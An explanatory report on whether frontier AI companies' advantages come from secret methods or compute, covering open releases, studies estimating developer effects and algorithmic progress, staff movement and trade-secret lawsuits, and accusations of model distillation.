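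A small group can control the code even if thousands of people can read it. Imagine a company, with invented numbers, in which 2,000 employees can open the main repository, 200 work on training the next model, and 20 decide which experiments get the most chips and when the main training run begins. Any of the 2,000 can read a file and perhaps copy it. But most can't change the training program without someone else's approval or start a large training run, and many wouldn't know why a particular setting has the value it does.

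The relevant group depends on the question. For the risk of a leak, it is the 2,000 readers, or the smaller number who can open the restricted repositories. A rival that wanted to rebuild the whole system would mostly need people from the 200. For the risk that a few people could steer an intelligence explosion, the relevant number is 20. Davidson's estimate is closest to this last number, though the people with the best ideas don't always control the chips.

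### What developers still share

PyTorch is one of several free tools that rival companies share. Google's JAX, like PyTorch, carries out the calculations involved in training. Nvidia publishes Megatron, a program that spreads the training of one model over thousands of chips. Programs such as vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, let a server answer many users at once. The largest companies change these tools or write their own, but a new developer can start with the free versions.

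Open-weight developers can't keep their architectures secret either, because anyone who wants to run a model needs to know how its layers fit together.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have published some of the most detailed papers on training. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model reported that the model had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) using about 2.8 million hours of chip time. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 paper explained how rewarding a model for correct answers had taught it to reason at length, and described two other approaches that had failed. In February 2025, DeepSeek also released several of the programs it used to train and serve its models efficiently. Moonshot's July 2025 paper on Kimi K2 described a method for keeping the training of a trillion-parameter model stable.

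DeepSeek nevertheless scored only 32 out of 100 in the transparency index, and Alibaba scored 26. Many of the 100 items concern things the public might want to know, such as data sources, energy use and effects on users. A rival engineer would care much more about the architecture and training method, so a developer can be fairly opaque to the public and still teach its competitors a great deal.

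### What an open-weight release leaves out

An open-weight release usually contains enough to run a model and too little to make it again.

| Component | Usually included? | What outsiders can't do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and architecture | Yes | Run or adapt the model |
| Program for running the model | Yes | Use the model without writing their own software |
| Paper on the training method | Often, in varying detail | Learn how the developer trained it |
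| Full training program | Rarely | Repeat the training without writing a new program |
| Training data, or a recipe for assembling it | No | Rebuild the model, or check whether it saw test questions in training |
| Training environments and scoring programs | Rarely | Repeat the practice on simulated tasks |
| Records of failed experiments | Rarely | Avoid the same dead ends |

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires to call an AI system open source. It must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Without this information, test results are also harder to trust. Wan and colleagues found that no company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

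Complete releases do exist. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The American non-profit Ai2 does much the same with its OLMo models. According to Stanford HAI, one of them, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so this doesn't put OLMo near today's frontier, but outsiders can study a fairly capable system from start to finish.

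### Does anyone understand code that AI wrote?

If AI systems write most of a company's code, fewer employees may understand it. People learn how a program works largely by writing and debugging it themselves. Someone who only approves an AI system's changes may know that the tests passed but not why the program is built as it is. As AI systems write more of the code, fewer people might be able to rebuild the system from memory, even as the number who can read it stays the same.

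AI may also have the opposite effect. The Reuters story notes that OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. The same agents could help new employees, who can ask what a program does instead of looking for the colleague who wrote it. But an agent can only explain what the code and documentation reveal. If a setting was chosen because of an experiment that nobody wrote down, the agent would have to guess the reason.

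The evidence on both sides is thin. Transformer cites company figures that AI produced more than 25% of new code at Google in 2024 and 20–30% at Microsoft, both from before the latest coding agents. These figures don't show how well engineers understand the code, since an engineer may understand an AI-written program well after reviewing it carefully. Transformer also raises the possibility that AI systems will one day communicate in code or languages that people can't follow, but this is speculation. A company could test its staff each year by asking them to predict what a change to the training program will do before they run it. No AI company appears to have published such a test.

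## How much of a model's performance comes from secret methods?

Outsiders can't read the private code, but they can compare how well different companies' models perform for the same amount of compute. If two companies use equal compute at about the same time and one model is clearly better, its developer had better methods, better data or better luck. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared hundreds of models this way in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found large differences between companies, but they also found that compute explains most of the performance of the best models. Their findings cover only models that answer without first reasoning at length. The most advanced models are now "reasoning models", which do reason at length first, and researchers know much less about them.

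### Turning test scores into compute

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each model's score comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects such as law and physics, with a correction for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute using a common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens of training data. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

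Percentages are awkward for this purpose because a model near the top of a test has little room left to improve. The researchers therefore converted each score to log-odds (the "logit"), which is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

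The researchers split the data into three periods, the first of twelve months and the other two of nine. The period effect is the same for all models from one period and represents progress shared by the whole field. Each of ten major companies has a developer effect, measured against a group of small developers. The remainder is specific to a single model. According to the equation, ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%.

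The same coefficient can convert any other effect into compute. Multiplying compute by *M* adds 0.789 × log10(*M*) to the log-odds, so an effect is worth as much as multiplying compute by

*M* = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The period effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to get the same score. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek (0.282 / 0.789 = 0.357) and about 61 for Microsoft (1.407 / 0.789 = 1.783).

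| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Clearly different from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | Yes |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | Yes |
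| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | No |

Microsoft and Nvidia lead the table, though neither had a model at the frontier. Both are known for small, efficient models. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The compute formula counts only this last step, not the compute used to train the larger model. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that other AI models had generated for that purpose. The factor of 61 therefore partly reflects compute used earlier on other models. Not all of this advantage is secret either, since both companies have published papers about these methods.

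### How much the company explains

A separate calculation divides the variation in scores among the factors, but each factor's contribution depends on the order in which they are added. In an invented example, compute alone explains 40% of the variation, the company alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. The company then contributes 30 percentage points if it is added first, but only 10 if it is added after compute. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, it would assign 20% of the variation to the company and 30% to compute.

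In the full sample of 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation. Mertens and colleagues put the companies' share at 14–34% across four samples: all 809 models, the 122 from major developers, and the halves of those 122 above and below the median compute. They also give a narrower range of 14–18% without saying which samples it covers, but it fits the two larger ones. The companies' share is 13.7% among the 122 models and, judging by what the other factors leave unexplained, about 18% among all 809. It can reach 34% in the halves because models within each half differ less in compute, so compute explains less of the variation.

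These shares depend on which models are in the sample. Adding more tiny models would change them, even if no company's methods got better or worse.

In the full sample, 47% of the variation is unrelated to compute, date or company. Even among models from the major developers, and after allowing for the company, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If each company had methods that worked every time, its models shouldn't differ this much. But some models are specialized, and one trained mainly for coding may do badly on questions about law.

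### The best models

Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model of the first period with the best of the last. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between the two companies only +0.3. The remainder contributed −1.3, which means GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. They calculate that compute accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which they round to 80–90%.

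Most of this depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. The estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, or 5,000 times as much as for Llama 2 70B, comes from a website that guesses the figures for closed models. A remainder of −1.3 corresponds to a 44-fold loss of efficiency. OpenAI may have trained a very inefficient model, but an estimate of compute that was far too high would produce the same result. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9. That would still be most of the rise, so the conclusion that compute dominated in this period is safer than the exact percentage.

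The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that website, and the general pattern held. But the top model in the reduced sample is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its methods in detail, so this check provides little evidence about the value of OpenAI's secrets.

Company methods matter more for smaller models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test had used about 10^23.1 operations. By the end of the sample, Minitron 4B had reached 18% with 10^21.4 operations, a fiftyfold reduction. Company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

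### The companies with the most to hide

The estimates that matter most for this question are the least precise in the table. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 2.16. This means OpenAI's compute efficiency could be anywhere from a fifth of a small developer's to about 550 times as high. Anthropic's estimate, 0.740 with a standard error of 0.663, is about as imprecise. The data are therefore consistent with both companies having very valuable secrets or none at all.

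One likely reason is that these companies' models are much larger than those of the small developers in the comparison. If the equation's coefficient for compute is slightly wrong, the error grows with the difference in size and is counted as part of the developer effect. Comparing large models only with each other reduces this problem. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the same conversion makes OpenAI about 1.8 times as efficient as Anthropic, four times as efficient as Google and DeepSeek, and around 30 times as efficient as Meta, while xAI comes out ahead of OpenAI. These ratios are only a rough guide, because they are based on a handful of models per company and partly on guessed compute figures. They do suggest that companies at or near the frontier, except Meta, differed less from each other than the factor of 61 implies.

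These estimates have other weaknesses. A developer effect includes everything that a company's models have in common, such as better data, practice on questions that resemble the test, and better engineering. In the leaderboard data, 770 models derive from only 211 base models, so many share a base model and the sample holds less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would. The estimate of shared progress is also unstable. Among the 122 models from major developers, it shrinks from 7.5 times to about 2.2 times, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

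Results are similar on MATH Level 5, a test of difficult school mathematics, but company methods matter somewhat more. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is also wider, at 186 times rather than 41 times. Mertens and colleagues think some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. That focus would count as a company advantage on this test but might not help with other work.

### Better data or better algorithms?

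Much of a company's advantage may come from its data rather than from clever algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Between the first year and the last, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could use the better data without adopting the newer recipe.

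A factor of 12 is about as large as the estimated effects for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it came entirely from text that anyone can download. Two companies with identical training programs could differ by that much if one had filtered its data carefully and the other hadn't. But the result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one needs so much text that heavy filtering can do harm. They also think the main value of better recipes was keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

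Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued for a similar conclusion before this experiment. But Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, for example in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Millidge thought even this method worked partly because earlier training data had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves.

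### How fast do methods improve?

A secret method loses value as everyone else's methods get better, so the rate of improvement matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms become roughly two to six times as efficient each year, while the compute for the largest models grows about fivefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates from different sources, all of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year.

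A wider set of estimates shows less agreement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. An earlier study by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare old and new models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The highest figure comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen.

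| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and public data, in small experiments | 1.57 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four estimates pooled, mainly of the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 2.5 times (range 1.5–7.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Released models on many tests, main method | 6 times (range 2–50) |
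| Epoch AI | Best guess that includes later stages of training | 10 times (range 2–50) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an existing level | 60 times |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure includes gains that a developer who is catching up can get by training on the outputs of a better model, which the first developer to reach that level could not do. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader added that newer models may be more closely tuned to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The author accepted both as important limitations.

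Nobody can yet separate the public and secret parts of yearly progress. Secret methods are only one possible explanation for the difference between the first row and the others. Patel and Han used only public methods, but their models were also tiny, and they left out synthetic data and everything that happens after the first stage of training. Some studies of released models also assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Ho made this assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it clearly false. He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

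### Insights that need a lot of compute

An idea can be public and still be worth much more to some developers than to others. One study found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all the innovations together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

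They then trained models of different sizes with the transformer and with the LSTM, the architecture it replaced. Both models' error fell steadily as compute increased, but the transformer's fell faster. Excluding the error that no model can remove, it was proportional to compute^−0.093 for the transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to compute^0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28), so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. The advantage is about seven times at 10^16 operations, a very small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352 times for a typical large model of 2023.

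The other big gain came from the one-sentence insight mentioned earlier, to increase training data in step with model size. Developers had previously followed a rule that favoured larger models and less data. By the researchers' formula, switching to the new rule saves almost no computation at 10^20 operations, which a single high-end chip can perform in a few days. The formula implies that the switch cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level and roughly 100 at 10^26 operations, although any company would have noticed that the old rule was wrong before reaching that scale.

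Together, these two changes make up 88%, on a log scale, of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Both changes had long been public. The researchers also found that algorithms may even have improved more slowly than hardware at small scale over the same period.

The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to models that used more than 10,000 times as many. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect by testing whether extra compute had become more valuable over time. Their estimates suggested it had, but the result could have been due to chance. Their data begin in late 2022, after developers had adopted the transformer and learned the new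 rule about data, so the test could hardly have detected either change.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case of this kind. Capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose a small developer has *T* = 10 and a large one has *T* = 100. When *A* is 10, their capabilities are 100 and 1,000. Then someone publishes an insight that raises *A* to 100. The small developer stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use the insight, while the large one rises to 10,000. Full publication has widened the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

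This may not be a fixed property of algorithms. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If so, a field short of compute might have found more methods that work well at small scale.

Owners of compute may also be the first to find such insights. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. His team tested several on a model with 165 million parameters, and three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. For the transformer, which depends on scale, he cites gains of 10 to 50 times in large models. Another advance, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare.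 Its benefits became obvious only when models grew, so a team without much compute might have tried it and dropped it.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson partly accepts this, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. He gives DeepSeek as an example of what a company can do with less. It trained V3 on weaker chips than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and with less than a tenth of the chip time. But most of the methods that helped DeepSeek are useful only in large models, so it still needed a large cluster to benefit from them.

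When a frontier company hides an insight that depends on scale, it mainly affects the few rivals with similar amounts of compute, because others could not have used the insight anyway. Those rivals are also the most able to find it themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secret progress at the frontier could make developers with little compute take much longer to catch up, but that they can still do so in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

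### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although training compute was still the largest factor.

The closest thing to an estimate for reasoning models is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025. Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more compute OpenAI would have needed in the first stage of training to make GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, as good as o1. On a test of graduate-level science, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, their overall estimate was roughly ten times, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. A comparison of two Claude models suggested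 that about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. Thinking for longer takes more compute, because the newer Claude wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it did so.

This estimate covers the gain from one idea and doesn't show how far ahead any company is now. OpenAI did not publish the training method when it released o1 in September 2024, but DeepSeek described a similar one four months later. The gain was close to zero on some tests. The two researchers also warn that they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on.

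Since then, methods seem to have become more important relative to training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. It also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, while using around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI mentions this comparison mainly as a warning, since it is unclear whether the difference reflects better methods, but it is one of the few public compute comparisons between two companies' reasoning models.

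If the factor of five were real, it would equal about a year's growth in the compute used for the largest models. A rival with the same methods could keep up using a fifth of the chips. The figure of 80–90% for compute is therefore probably too high for today's frontier, and it doesn't measure how companies with similar compute compare. Among such companies, secret methods could be worth several times the compute, or very little. Nobody appears to have published estimates of developer effects for reasoning models, and reliable ones will be hard to make while companies don't disclose how much compute they use in the later stages of training.

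## How does knowledge leave the company that developed it?

A secret method gives its owner an advantage only until rivals have it too. They may read about it, hire someone who knows it, work it out for themselves, steal it, or train their own models on the outputs of the owner's model. Each route transfers a different mix of insights, code, weights and tacit know-how.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

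*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Within seven months, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them.

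Cottier thought the obstacles varied by developer. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. For most others, the main obstacle was a shortage of compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models this large. Getting the algorithmic insights was not much of an obstacle, because most were in published papers.

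| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates, with 90% ranges for the costs. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and some from public tools and papers.

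Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that a group with about $10 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 with only four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. A group with $2 million would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because it could hardly afford a failed run.

Before Meta's OPT-175B, other developers had built nine GPT-3-like models, and none had made the weights widely available. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible to get Meta's weights. The core teams he counted across all the models totaled 73 people. Releasing the weights therefore let many more people run such a model than had built one.

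Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its study because neither seemed to have mattered up to then. The study also covers only publicly known models. Frontier models have become far more expensive since 2022 and their developers publish less, so the figures of 7 and 23 months may not hold for newer models.

### Publication

OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but this held others back only for a while. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) describes how Nvidia researchers worked out much of what was missing and published it in the Megatron code. Meta used Megatron for OPT-175B. The Israeli company AI21 Labs and two open research groups, EleutherAI and BigScience, also used it. A student who had copied GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, said that with Megatron and enough money "a high school student could do it".

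A company can withhold its own code but can't control what other developers publish. They release tools, datasets and smaller models that each supply a missing piece, until someone can rebuild the secret model without its owner's help. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade".

Developers with free code still needed compute. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with free chips from a cloud company, but its model reached only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. BigScience finished its model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer with €3 million from state research agencies.

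Published methods still move quickly between companies with enough compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has an architecture similar to the one DeepSeek described for V3 seven months earlier. Publication is also the easiest route to document, since papers have dates and usually cite what they build on. It is a good way to share insights, as well as code or weights if the developer includes them. Much less tacit know-how spreads this way, because papers rarely explain, for example, how staff noticed that a training run was going wrong.

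A company can delay publication rather than refuse to publish. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought the delays probably slowed rivals down, but he didn't estimate by how much. A company that waits also risks another developer publishing first and taking the credit.

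### Staff moves

People who change employers take their experience with them. Former OpenAI staff, including the GPT-3 paper's first author, founded Anthropic in 2021 and had a competitive language model within about two years. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google.

California law makes it easy for engineers to move directly from one frontier company to another. It voids non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a competitor after they leave. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the state strengthened the ban in January 2024 to cover agreements signed outside California and to let employees sue over them.

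The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology companies around Boston, where courts did enforce non-competes. The leaks of secrets that Hanson saw as the drawback of moving to Silicon Valley therefore have a legal basis. By contrast, Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. After a year, much of what a researcher knows about a specific model may be out of date.

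California courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee in a similar job will be unable to avoid using its secrets. A California court rejected this argument in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains. A company in California has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

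### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's company xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, according to xAI. It alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material, and sued OpenAI for misappropriating its trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, but the judge found that the facts in the complaint did not support this. Those facts concerned the employees' conduct before they joined OpenAI rather than OpenAI's own, and xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the material.

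A court order that xAI won early on had made its case harder. The order kept one of the two engineers out of OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because he never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

The judge let xAI file a new complaint, which it did in March. This one relied on a recruiting presentation in which the same engineer had allegedly revealed how xAI carried out the later stages of Grok 4's training. Lin dismissed it on 15 June and did not allow another. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a candidate about past work is a normal part of hiring. Even if the engineer revealed secrets, OpenAI would only have received them passively, which does not count as acquiring them under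 the federal statute.

xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports. OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of its legal costs. The judge refused on 30 September, according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, because the allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious". The rulings concern what xAI was able to allege. They don't establish whether any of its methods reached OpenAI.

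To win a trade-secret case, a company probably needs the kind of evidence Apple says it has. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets. It alleges that OpenAI's head of hardware told Apple employees to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews, and that another former Apple employee downloaded Apple's files while working for OpenAI. Apple has not proved any of this, and OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. Even if Apple wins, the law will still mostly protect files and objects and do little about what people remember. OpenAI can also cite a 2020 case in which Apple successfully defended its right to hire people with a competitor's knowledge.

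### Why use of a stolen method is hard to prove

In older trade-secret cases, the evidence was often visible from outside. An article on Mondaq gives the example of Autodesk, which sued a rival whose design program had the same odd bugs as its own. In another case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former executive's new firm of using its code. The new firm had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the executive's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court found this and other indirect evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction.

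A copied training method leaves much less evidence. Suppose a company learns from a rival's file that it should change the order in which its model practises tasks. It rewrites its own program and trains a new model, which does 3% better on a coding test. Better data could have produced the same gain, and the new model's weights are billions of numbers that do not show why the company chose that order. The program never leaves the company's servers, so the rival cannot check it for bugs that match its own.

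Timing doesn't help much either. Frontier companies release new models every few months and all of them are improving, so a sudden gain is not suspicious in the way WeRide's ten weeks were.

The Mondaq article attributes much of the difficulty to even the developers of these models not fully understanding how they work. This seems only partly right. It may be impossible to trace an ability to particular weights, but a company's code history, experiment records and staff messages could show quite clearly whether someone copied a file. However, a plaintiff usually sees such records only after the judge lets the case proceed, and xAI never got that far.

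### Rediscovery

Once people know that something works, they can search for the method with much less risk. Suppose a company has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test on its main cluster. Testing them in random order will take 5.5 months on average. If a rival's announcement makes clear which idea works, the company needs one month, even if the announcement contains no technical details.

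GPT-3 seems to have had an effect like this. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier guesses that knowing about it brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18. He also asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, and averaged three answers:

- 25 months later than it came, from the long-run trend in training compute (weight 30%)
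- 2 months later, after allowing for the fact that the largest models often run well ahead of the trend (weight 50%)
- 12 months later, from a remark by one researcher (weight 20%)

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, or about 11 months. This figure is rough, because the three answers are far apart and the weights are a matter of judgement. It suggests that OpenAI was unusually willing to spend money on size, which rivals could imitate as soon as they saw the result.

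Rediscovery is often hard to distinguish from other routes. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. GPT-3 then gave DeepMind an extra push. An outsider can't tell how much of DeepMind's language model Gopher was due to the company's own plans, to GPT-3, or to people who knew what OpenAI was working on.

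The reasoning models of 2024 are a more recent example. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret but disclosed in September that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Others could learn from this which direction was worth trying, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks. But OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used a shortcut.

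### Distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek's researchers answered later that year, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They said that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used in the first stage of training might have contained text written by such models.

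US developers made larger accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Anthropic then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

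Critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accusations are true. A more serious problem is that Anthropic published totals without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts or what the three companies did with the answers.

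The totals are at least large enough to matter. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, so it could not replace the first stage of training. The later stages need much less data. For example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. Anthropic's figure for MiniMax is about 16 times those 800,000, and its figure for DeepSeek is less than a fifth of them.

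Studies of how well distillation works have reached different results. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained several open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the results almost as much as ChatGPT's own answers, but tests of knowledge and ability showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model from Alibaba on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from about 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it think for longer.

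DeepSeek's R1 paper provides the most useful comparison. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two separate ways. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought it to 47% on the same contest, while distillation from R1 brought it to 73% with far less compute. Both results depended on a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics. R1's examples may mainly have taught it to use what it knew, and a contest with short, checkable answers is an especially favourable case.

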